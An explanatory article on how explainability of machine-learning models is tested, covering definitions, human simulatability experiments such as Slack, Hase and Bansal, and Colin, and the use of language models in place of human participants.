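# How to test whether a machine-learning model is explainable

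## What is being tested when a model is called explainable?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make models and their outputs understandable to people. A machine-learning model turns inputs into an output using a procedure fitted to past examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Lenders use such models to decide on credit, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals to read scans. Developers describe some of these models as explainable, as if a model either is or isn't, but there is no agreed test for explainability. Researchers have proposed many tests, and much of their disagreement comes from testing different things under the same name.

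### A loan model with four inputs

A small invented case helps to fix the vocabulary. A lender has records of past loans, with a rating of how well each borrower repaid. Training a model on those records means letting a computer find the numbers that bring the model's scores closest to the ratings. Say the result is a linear regression, which is a weighted sum:

score = 20 + (0.8 × income) − (0.5 × debt) − (12 × missed payments) + (2 × years in job)

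Income is in thousands of pounds a year, debt is the percentage of income that goes on repayments, and missed payments are those from the past two years. The lender approves applicants who score 30 or more. One applicant earns £30,000, spends 40% of it on repayments, has missed one payment and has held her job for three years. Her score is 20 + 24 − 20 − 12 + 6 = 18, so the lender turns her down.

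An explanation is a representation of a model, or of one of its outputs, for some audience and purpose. The formula is a global explanation because it covers every possible applicant. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the finding that she fell 12 points short and that the missed payment lowered her score by 12. Both explanations come directly from the model's structure, which makes the regression inherently explainable.

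If the lender replaces the regression with a neural network of several million weights, the model becomes a black box, meaning that an engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to follow how they produce a score. Any explanation has to come from a separate method applied after training, and is usually called a post-hoc explanation.

One common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. Suppose that, in the regression, the average past applicant earned £35,000, spent 30% on debt, had 0.5 missed payments and had held a job for five years, which gives a score of 37. The rejected applicant scores 19 points lower, and feature attribution divides that gap into −4 for income, −5 for debt, −6 for the missed payment and −4 for time in the job. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced the SHAP method and grouped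 six existing techniques that produce additive lists like this one. The scores depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If she is compared with someone who has no missed payments, the score for her missed payment doubles to −12, even though the model is the same.

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the black box. The best-known local version is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built to work on any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the black box's output for each, gives more weight to the copies that lie close to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

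L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, L measures how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the input x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. So accuracy gives way to simplicity by design, and the match need hold only near x.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to explaining black-box models when the stakes are high and urged the use of models that people can read directly. She reserves the word "interpretable" for those models. Usage still varied among authors in October 2026, when Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, listed some papers that distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable" and others that use them interchangeably. It is simplest to treat the two words as synonyms and to call the models Rudin recommends "inherently explainable".

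### The model, the explanation and the audience

A test can evaluate the model, one explanation of it, or the understanding that a particular audience has gained. A good result for one does not imply a good result for the others.

An explanation can be good even when the model it explains is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on posts kept out of training. LIME showed that its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class because of an accident in how the posts were formatted. The explanation worked, and it revealed that nobody should rely on the classifier. The field would say that the classifier lacked trustworthiness, which means deserving reliance in a given use.

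A model that is very easy to explain can also be explained badly. The lender with the four-input regression, for example, could blame the applicant's income alone in its letter to her. "Explainable" means that a good explanation *can* be given, so one failed attempt does not show that a model is unexplainable. One good explanation is enough to establish that it is explainable to the audience concerned.

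With a black box, it is harder to tell whether the model or the explanation has failed. A heatmap, a feature attribution for images, might highlight the background of a photograph instead of the animal in it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a viewer cannot tell whether the model used the wrong pixels or the explanation method misreported a sound model. A sensible-looking heatmap can also mislead, since a flawed method can make a flawed model look sound. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people.

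Even a faithful explanation may not help its readers judge a model's decisions. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues showed 8,860 adults five imaginary credit applications that a simple algorithm had helped to decide, and asked them to accept or challenge each decision. Some decisions rested on wrong data and others on a faulty rule. Each participant received one of four explanations, ranging from an overview of the available data to an account that included the exact rule. People who were told more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident but, on average, made worse judgements. The data overview led to the best judgements overall, though it made wrong data harder to spot. The algorithm was simplified, and catching errors is a narrower task than understanding, but the explanation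 with the exact rule was about as accurate as an explanation can get, and it did not make readers' judgements more accurate.

Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe a chain in which a method supplies information, the information is supposed to produce understanding, and the understanding is supposed to serve a goal such as fairness or warranted trust. A test of one link is weak evidence about the next. They warn that neither the faithfulness of an explanation nor people's satisfaction with it shows that anyone has understood the system.

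### Lipton's three levels

Even when a test targets the model, its designer still has to specify which property of the model it measures. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the term. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined and that researchers did not share an unstated definition. He distinguished post-hoc explanation from transparency, which is how well people can understand a model's workings, and divided transparency into three levels.

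*Simulatability* concerns the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Lipton notes that a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, may be enormous even though the path any one case takes through it is short. A person can then easily follow a single case without being able to take in the whole tree. Later researchers measured simulatability by how well people predict a model's outputs, usually with and without an explanation.

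*Decomposability* requires each of a model's inputs, weights and calculations to have an intuitive meaning. Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. For example, in a linear model, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Fitting a linear model provably leads to a single best answer. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. He also observed that humans, often held up as able to explain themselves, are not transparent at any of these levels.

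The loan regression does well on all three, but a small change can make it fail one while still passing another. With 10,000 inputs, the fitting procedure is just as well understood, but nobody can take in the whole model. If the model keeps four inputs but one is a "stability index" that another company computes in secret, anyone can still do the sum, but they won't know what that input means. This is why Lipton rejected the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. A very large linear model or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact network, and linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy. He concluded that any claim about interpretability must first specify a definition. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by Lipton's levels and calls interpretability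 ill-defined.

### Testing with people and without them

Lipton's levels describe a model but do not specify how to collect evidence about it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) address that problem in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They define interpretability as the extent to which a system can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human". They argue that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. For example, no one can list in advance every way a loan decision could be unfair. Machines that sort mail by postal code need no explanation, because errors do little harm or the problem is well studied. The paper then distinguishes three kinds of evaluation.

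*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, which gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive. For example, loan officers would handle applications with and without the explanations, and researchers would count the errors the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline: how much explanations written by another person help.

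*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that volunteers can take the place of experts. Researchers may give volunteers an explanation and an applicant's details, then ask them to predict the model's decision or say what would have to change to reverse it. They may also just ask which of two explanations is better, though that comes closer to measuring plausibility than understanding.

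*Functionally grounded* evaluation measures explanation quality through a formal stand-in, such as the number of weights in a regression or the depth of a tree, without involving people. It is inexpensive and easy to repeat. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one, and they insist that the evaluation should match the claim. For example, counting weights is not enough to show that doctors will understand the result.

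That advice has had limited effect. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% reported a test of faithfulness and 11% a study with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found experiments with people in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. That figure is almost certainly too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", and so must have missed many experiments. The 11% is a better guide for mainstream machine-learning research, though it is still a small minority. Many of the experiments that Suh and colleagues did find were also weak, since they simply asked participants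 whether they thought the method was explainable.

### Audience, language and purpose

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition refers to "a human" without saying which one. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) started from that gap in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, written with healthcare in mind. In their definition, an explanation re-expresses a model in a different medium that people can share. It is accurate if someone could use it to reproduce the model's results, allowing for some extra calculation. It has an audience, a language (which can include charts and formulas) and a purpose. A good explanation is accurate, uses language the audience understands, and helps achieve the purpose. A model is explainable if somebody can create a good explanation of it.

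If the four inputs are clearly defined, the formula does all of this for a statistician who wants to know which factors drive the loan scores, so the regression is explainable to her.

The rejected applicant wants to know how to get the loan. The formula is as accurate as before, but she may not understand it. Merry and colleagues discuss a patient who asks why he is at high risk of heart disease. A regression equation helps him only if a clinician interprets it, which is hard to reconcile with calling the model inherently explainable. Telling the applicant that her missed payment lowered her score by 12 points is clear and useful, since her score will rise to exactly 30 once the payment drops out of the two-year window. Strictly, though, this is not an accurate expression of the *model*, because she could not use it to work out anyone else's score. A one-page points table would let her do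 that. Merry and colleagues give a similar example: New Zealand's primary-care handbook turned a heart-risk model into coloured charts, which are accurate to within a band such as 2.5–5% and which doctors can show to patients. The lender would have to try the points table on applicants to find out whether they understand it.

A regulator may want proof that the model does not discriminate. Merry and colleagues suggest that an approximation might not be enough for this, and that the explanation may have to be based directly on the model in use. The formula meets that requirement, but a surrogate for the neural network would not, even if it were adequate for a researcher looking for hypotheses. The formula shows that applicants earn points for time in their job, but the regulator also needs data about applicants to learn whether this penalises parents who took years off work.

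So the answer for the same regression is a clear yes in one case, a yes that depends on an untested table in another, and a yes that meets only part of the regulator's needs in the third. The definition has a drawback, which its authors acknowledge. If explainability depends on the audience, "a common metric is not possible", or at least may not be. A developer could not give the loan model a single explainability score, such as 0.9, that holds for every audience. Comparisons would still make sense for a fixed audience and purpose, but someone would have to redo them for each new audience or purpose. In 2025 the same authors proposed a further criterion, which requires a checked account of every part of a model.

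### Verdicts and rankings

Under the 2021 definition, a model is either explainable in a given context or not, but most measures in the literature can only rank models. By size, a regression with four weights ranks as more explainable than one with forty, but that doesn't show that four is few enough or that forty is too many. Speith and Langer note that there is no agreed limit on size, and that some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones. Rankings also fail between different kinds of model, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wondered how anyone would compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few typical examples. The definition sets no cutoff either, so it doesn't settle whether the loan model is explainable to applicants if seven in ten can use the points table correctly.

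Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that had introduced ways of evaluating explanations without human subjects, and sorted these measures into 41 groups of similar ones. Few of the measures came with a threshold for a good explanation. The reviewers suggest comparing an explanation with a naive or random one, which can show that it is better than that baseline but not that it is good enough. They also found that writers use "interpretability", "transparency", "understandability" and "explainability" inconsistently. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) compares eleven surveys of the subject and finds that the measures are named inconsistently too, with papers giving the same name to different measures and different names to measures of the same property.

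People who use these methods at work notice the confusion. Most of the practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) wanted common definitions of the basic terms. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods. Three-quarters had found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

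## Can people predict what the model will do?

In a simulatability test, people predict a model's outputs, on the assumption that anyone who understands the rule a model follows can apply it to new cases. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) even call a model interpretable if people can predict its output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two versions of the task. In *forward simulation*, people see a new input and predict the output. With the loan regression, the input might be an applicant who earns £40,000, spends 30% of it on repayments, has missed one payment and has held her job for two years. Her score is 20 + 32 − 15 − 12 + 4 = 29, which is one point too low for approval, so the correct prediction is a rejection.

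In *counterfactual simulation*, people see an input and its output, then predict the output after the input is changed. The applicant who scored 18 spent 40% of her income on repayments. If she cut that to 20%, her score would rise to 28 and the lender would still reject her. Anyone with the formula can work this out. Someone who knows only that she fell 12 points short and lost 12 points for a missed payment can predict the effect of removing that payment from her record, but not the effect of lowering her repayments. The result of a counterfactual test therefore depends on which changes the researcher picks.

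To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers compare two conditions:

effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict 60% of outputs correctly after seeing examples of the model's decisions, and 75% after seeing the same examples with explanations, the explanations improved accuracy by 15 percentage points. Researchers need to subtract the first score because a model can be easy to predict without any explanation, as with a black box that approves 99% of applicants.

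### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability in Lipton's original sense. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had made a full effort. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a tiny neural network. The models had learned from invented data with two to five variables, labelled only with letters. Participants worked out each model's output for one input, then answered a "what if" question about the same input with one value changed. Guessing would have been right half the time on either task.

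| Model | Correct simulations | Correct "what if" answers | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Not all of these differences are statistically significant. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if chance alone were at work, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Slack and colleagues considered 28 tests, so they multiplied every p-value by 28, a standard protection against lucky results. After that correction, the trees beat both other models on both tasks by a wide margin. The regressions beat the networks on the "what if" question (p = 0.003) but not on simulation, where the corrected value is 1.3, which is above 1 only because of the multiplication. The networks' 499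 correct "what if" answers did not differ significantly from guessing (corrected p = 0.78).

Those last two results depend on the correction. Dividing the p-values by 28 to undo it gives about 0.046 and 0.028, so without it the regressions would have significantly beaten the networks on simulation, and the networks would have significantly beaten guessing on "what if". The evidence for the advantage of trees is stronger. Slack and colleagues called a model "locally interpretable" only if people succeeded on both tasks, and concluded that the trees and regressions qualified and the networks did not.

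The simulation task probably does not measure understanding, because a correct answer mainly shows that the instructions were easy enough to follow. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet. They multiplied each input by a printed weight, added up the results, and put the total into a final formula, which they could paste into a search engine. Someone could complete every line without learning which inputs mattered, and someone who understood the model perfectly could fail because of one multiplication error.

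The "what if" question is more revealing. Participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it, and they spent much less time on this question. With a regression, people can see that the changed input has a small weight and infer that the total will barely move. There is no such shortcut with a network, because a change passes through several nodes that can cancel or amplify it. Slack and colleagues hold that a model shouldn't be called locally interpretable unless people can do both tasks. They give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how a small change in the facts would affect it.

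The paper also proposed a measure that needs no participants, the *operation count*, which is the number of arithmetic and true-or-false steps a computer performs when it runs the model on one input. In the paper's example decision tree, an input that passes through five branches takes 17 operations and one that passes through ten takes 32. A tree can therefore be easy to follow for one input and hard for another. Researchers can also use the operation count to compare trees, regressions and networks on one scale, which they can't do by counting weights or branches.

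The evidence that the number of operations shows how well people can predict a model is mixed. In this study, the count was a reasonable guide to effort, because participants took longer as it rose, and some needed more than half an hour for a neural network. But it was a guide to accuracy only for decision trees, where accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. The regressions and networks showed no clear trend, and their counts did not overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the type of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations, but only the networks were that large.

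### What slows people down

An operation count treats every step as equally hard. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether different kinds of complexity are equally hard for people. They wrote sets of rules by hand, in the style of a machine-learning system, about which meals or medicines suited an alien, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted recommendations, checked suggested ones, and judged whether a change in the circumstances would alter the answer.

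Across six experiments, the researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts in them, and how often the same conditions recurred. A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules share. For example, a rule set might define "bad day" as rainy weather plus a grumpy mood, and then refer to bad days. Extra concepts slowed people down most, by around 20 seconds. Extra length added around 10 seconds, an effect that was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repetition added a few seconds at most, which could have been chance.

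The researchers were surprised that people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined a concept separately and named it than when each rule spelled it out in full. Programmers routinely break complex logic into named parts to make it readable, but here doing so made the rules harder to use, perhaps because readers had to jump between lines.

None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy, but complexity may still do harm. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would show up mainly as lost time. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people they had recruited. Earlier experiments with models of apartment prices had found that people simulate longer models less accurately. Still, a developer can learn from the study that removing a concept is likely to help more than removing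 a repetition, which a count of rules alone would not show.

### Knowing the task instead of the model

On real tasks, people can often predict what a model will do by solving the task themselves. Using invented data and aliens avoids this problem.

Suppose the lender's neural network correctly predicts 90% of the time whether a borrower will repay, and an experienced loan officer who knows nothing about the network is always right. When asked to predict the network's output for 200 applicants, she gives her own judgment of whether each will repay. The network is right about 180 of them, so she matches it 180 times and scores 90%. A researcher might wrongly conclude that she understands the network well.

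The researcher can fix this by sampling the network's correct outputs and errors equally. The network made 20 errors, so the researcher tests the officer on those and on 20 correct outputs. The officer's own opinion now matches the network's output in 20 of the 40 cases, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

The same holds for people who are less than perfect at the task. Let *a* be the share of test cases that the model gets right and *t* the share that the person gets right. With two possible outputs, and if the person is equally good on the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong, they will agree in a share of cases equal to

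a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

The first part covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. When *a* is one half, the result is one half whatever the value of *t*, so knowledge of the task no longer helps.

Subtracting the accuracy without an explanation doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an explanation contains useful facts about lending but nothing about the network, and it raises a novice's own accuracy on the lending task from 70% to 90%. If the network is right in 90% of the test cases, the novice's agreement with it rises from 66% to 82%. The explanation appears to have an effect of 16 points, although the novice has learned nothing about the network, whereas the balanced test would show no effect.

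An unbalanced test can also hide a real effect. Suppose an explanation lets the loan officer predict half of the network's errors and still predict all its successes. Her score rises from 90% to 95% on the ordinary sample, but from 50% to 75% on the balanced one.

A balanced sample, in which half the outputs are wrong, does not resemble normal use. The officer's 75% is good evidence that she has learned something about the network, but it is not an estimate of how often she would predict its outputs correctly at work.

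### Explanations that contain the answer

Another weakness of forward simulation is that an explanation can reveal the output people are asked to predict. LIME, for instance, normally displays the model's predicted probability, so a participant who reads "91% likely to repay" can predict the approval without understanding the model. Colin and colleagues describe the extreme case of a heatmap that only encodes the predicted class. It would earn a perfect score without showing anything about how the model works.

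Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found a flaw in three earlier studies, which had used the same cases for explanation and testing. In their own study, participants saw explanations of some cases and predicted the model's output on others. Colin and colleagues did the same and showed no explanations during the test. Participants then have to work out a general rule and apply it to new cases, which is much closer to understanding.

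When people can't look back at the examples, the test partly measures memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned for this reason. Colin and colleagues let people consult the training images while they answered. In counterfactual tests, people can keep the explanation in view because it is about the original input, while the question is about an altered version.

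### Which explanations have helped

Hase and Bansal combined these precautions in one experiment. They trained 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions about two kinds of neural network. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Students first studied examples without explanations and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. The researchers balanced the models' successes and errors. They required an answer to every question, because letting people skip the hard ones would favour explanations that cover only a few cases.

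They compared five methods:

- LIME, which lists the most influential inputs with weights.
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the same output.
- A prototype method, which shows the most similar typical example.
- A decision-boundary method, which shows step by step how an input could change until the output flips.
- A combination of all four.

Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, and the prototype method raised it on counterfactual questions by about 9.5 points, with almost as wide a margin. The combination had no clear effect, although students rated it among the best. Even the two positive results call for caution, because the paper reports 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold by luck if no explanation had any effect. Hase and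 Bansal also warn that their margins are wide and that other methods may help by amounts they could not detect.

An explanation can be accurate and still useless for prediction, as one study's example shows. A network rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule for that rating was the single word "bittersweet". An altered version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes, and the network rated it negative. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no clue about the new rating. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students got 7 of 13 predictions right.

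Colin and colleagues objected that every student in this study saw the examples first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. They therefore gave each condition to different people. They recruited 1,150 online workers, of whom 723 passed the screening, and tested six kinds of heatmap on three image tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. One group saw no heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention.

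The results varied greatly with the task:

- *Huskies and wolves.* The model relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people without heatmaps predicted 63% of its outputs and people with the best method, Grad-CAM, predicted 84%.
- *Leaves from two plant families.* Three methods helped, but by less. People without heatmaps reached 79% by the last round, and those with the three methods 82–86%.
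- *Kit foxes and red foxes.* No method helped.

Only one method, SmoothGrad, gave a significant improvement on both of the first two tasks. According to the researchers, heatmaps failed on foxes because a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part. When a heatmap highlights snow, the rule is obvious, but when it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. Consistent with this explanation, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

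Colin and colleagues also report usefulness differently, dividing accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them. This affects comparisons because a rise from 50% to 60% and one from 80% to 90% are both 10 points, but the ratios are 1.20 and 1.13.

These studies predate chatbots that explain their answers in fluent prose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test on GPT-4, by then an old model. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how it would answer an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

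The type of change to the question affected accuracy more than the explanation did. When the new question added relevant facts, people predicted correctly 76% of the time without an explanation and 82% with one. When it overturned an assumption in the original, they scored 36% without an explanation and 40% with one, worse than guessing. Some explanations misled people. One participant correctly predicted how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether police work is dangerous, then switched to the wrong answer because the explanation of an earlier answer had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. Other explanations may have improved predictions without helping people understand GPT-4. One volunteer used a fact about school-lunch programmes from GPT-4's explanation to predict its next answer, but that fact would have helped just as much with answering the question directly,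 so task knowledge is again a confound.

A study needs a condition without explanations to show whether explanations help people predict a model's choices. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, a pilot study from November 2026, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams asked 33 people to predict which of four bird species an image model had chosen. They were right between 33% and 52% of the time, depending on the kind of explanation. The results compare four kinds of explanation with one another but not with images alone, so they can only suggest which kind is best. Small samples like this one are common because experiments with people are slow and expensive, which is one reason some researchers now use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines this practice.

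### Whose predictions count, and how many must be right

If "explainable" means explainable to a stated audience, a simulation test is evidence only about people like its participants. Hase and Bansal chose students with some technical training because their explanations involved probabilities. Colin and colleagues used online workers. They acknowledge that their measure ignores expertise, although the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. None of these experiments tested loan applicants, judges or doctors on models that affect their lives or work.

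Screening narrows the audience further. Lage and colleagues had good reason to remove people who were rushing through for the money, but their screening also removes people who tried and could not follow the rules. Those people's results matter to a developer who wants to know whether the public can use an explanation.

No study set a pass mark in advance for calling a model explainable. Slack and colleagues compared their results with guessing, and on that basis reported strong support for the simulatability of neural networks, even though participants got the networks' outputs wrong four times in ten. With 930 participants, even a small advantage over guessing is statistically significant, but a lawyer who has to check a risk score needs to do far better than chance. Similarly, an explanation that raises accuracy from 50% to 65% has clearly helped, but people still get 35% of the outputs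 wrong.

An average also doesn't show who is failing. If people predict 77% of outputs correctly, everyone may be right about three times in four, or roughly half may understand the model completely while the rest guess. Slack and colleagues couldn't distinguish these cases because they gave each person only one simulation per type of model. The difference matters when deciding whether to rewrite the explanation or give some readers more help.

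A defensible pass mark would have to be based on how the model is used. For example, a lender might require that nine in ten applicants correctly predict how paying off a debt would affect the model's output. The lender would still have to judge how much error is tolerable, because no experiment can determine that.

### Prediction as one ability among several

Even a perfect score leaves open whether prediction amounts to understanding. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, reply that researchers should treat understanding as a set of abilities, of which prediction is one. They illustrate the set with a system that ranks job applicants:

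- *Recognising* what an output means, such as that an applicant came tenth.
- *Assessing* whether the output is adequate or fair.
- *Predicting* how the system will rank someone.
- *Intervening* to get a different result, by changing the application or the system.
- *Explaining* what caused a result or how the system works.
- *Designing* a system that meets given requirements.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but they do not always build on the earlier ones. Someone may be able to explain how a ranking was produced without knowing enough about the job to assess it. People can also predict what a system will do without knowing how it works. In one of their examples, a careers consultant can tell from experience that a company's system will favour a certain applicant. Similarly, in an experiment by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*,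 some participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong rule.

One objection is that people can display an ability without understanding, by making lucky guesses or repeating an explanation they haven't grasped. Speith and colleagues answer that lucky guessing isn't really predicting, and that a better test would expose it. Researchers can ask people to predict many altered cases or to restate an explanation in their own words. These tests are good at detecting luck, but they work less well for the consultant, because her predictions are reliable. Only a test of another ability, such as explaining, would reveal what she lacks.

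The opposite objection is that someone might understand a system and still fail a test, for instance because they can't put their knowledge into words. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not capture understanding completely, but they defend the approach as useful because abilities, unlike private states of mind, can be measured. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued for dropping such concepts and checking directly whether a system is fair or safe. Speith and colleagues respond that checking often requires someone to understand the system, and that naming the ability makes clear what that person must be able to do.

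The choice of test therefore depends on the audience's purpose. A rejected applicant who wants to be approved next time needs to intervene, so the lender should test whether she can identify a change that would get her approved. An auditor checking for discrimination has to assess whether the model's past decisions were fair and predict whether future ones will be. Forward simulation tests part of what the auditor needs but very little of what the applicant needs.

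## Can a language model replace the human subjects?

In an automated simulatability test, a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network trained to continue text, replaces the people who predict a model's outputs. An LLM used this way is called an LLM simulator. Researchers use simulators mainly because people are expensive. In *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), collecting human predictions for 1,848 prompts took ten people 40 hours each. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 versions of their test, each with 20 predictions, for about $7. At that price, a developer can retest an explanation method after every change.

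### How an automated test works

ConSim tests concept-based explanations of text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The classifier turns each biography into a long list of numbers, and a concept is a pattern that recurs in those lists. Readers can't interpret the pattern directly, so the researchers describe it by, for example, the five words that activate it most strongly. The explanation lists which concepts count for or against each occupation.

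The simulator receives a prompt with three parts:

1. *The task.* The prompt describes the task and names the possible classes. It may also list the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. *Learning examples.* The simulator sees 20 biographies with the classifier's predictions, and sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction.
3. *New inputs.* The simulator predicts the classifier's output for 20 more biographies, this time without explanations, which could give the answers away.

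The score is the share of those 20 predictions that match the classifier's outputs. Researchers compare it with the score from the same prompt without the explanations. As in the more careful human studies, the classifier got half of the 40 biographies wrong, so knowing the right answers should not be enough to predict its outputs.

Poché and colleagues used the scores to rank five methods of finding concepts. The best was non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each input as a sum of parts. Two other methods, PCA and SVD, scored worse than giving no explanation. GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings.

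Explanations made no measurable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions when the prompt contained the real class names. It could answer "surgeon" from a description of someone who operates on patients, without using any of the concepts. The researchers therefore hid the names, replacing "Surgeon" with "Class_0", and explanations then clearly improved its predictions.

The older ALMANACS benchmark dealt with the same problem by using questions with no right answer, on 12 topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. GPT-4 was given ten questions, along with a small language model's probability of answering yes to each, and then predicted that probability for a new question. Averaged over the topics, none of the four kinds of explanation tested made GPT-4's predictions more accurate than they were without explanations.

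Mills and colleagues also checked that GPT-4 could use a good explanation. They built a simple artificial model and gave GPT-4 a rough description of it, which cut the error in GPT-4's predictions from 0.54 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Giving GPT-4 the model's exact weights cut the error to 0.16. The language models in the benchmark were small by today's standards, but the check is still worth copying because it helps show whether poor predictions are due to the explanation or the simulator.

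### High scores without an explanation

In September 2026, Poché and a largely different team re-examined ConSim's approach in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used six datasets covering news topics, occupations, film reviews and emotions, took one existing classifier for each, and repeated every test with 50 different sets of examples. The ranking was broadly the same as before, in that the same kinds of method beat the no-explanation baseline and PCA and SVD again ranked near the bottom.

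The team then extended the test to feature attributions and to rationales, here meaning justifications written by a small LLM. They left the class names visible and used four simulators. The table shows how adding explanations to the prompt changed the simulators' predictions. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Simulator | Concepts (three prompts) | Attributions | Rationales |
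|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better in all three | Better | No clear change |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better in two | No clear change | No clear change |
| Phi-4 | Better in all three | No clear change | No clear change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse in two | Worse | Worse |

Even where concepts helped, the gain was generally only one to three percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B was the weakest of the four simulators, which may be part of why it did worse with explanations.

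The team also tried a prompt with only the task description and class names, leaving out the explanations and the classifier's predictions. Simulators given this prompt still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. On these balanced samples, a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. A simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 0.7.

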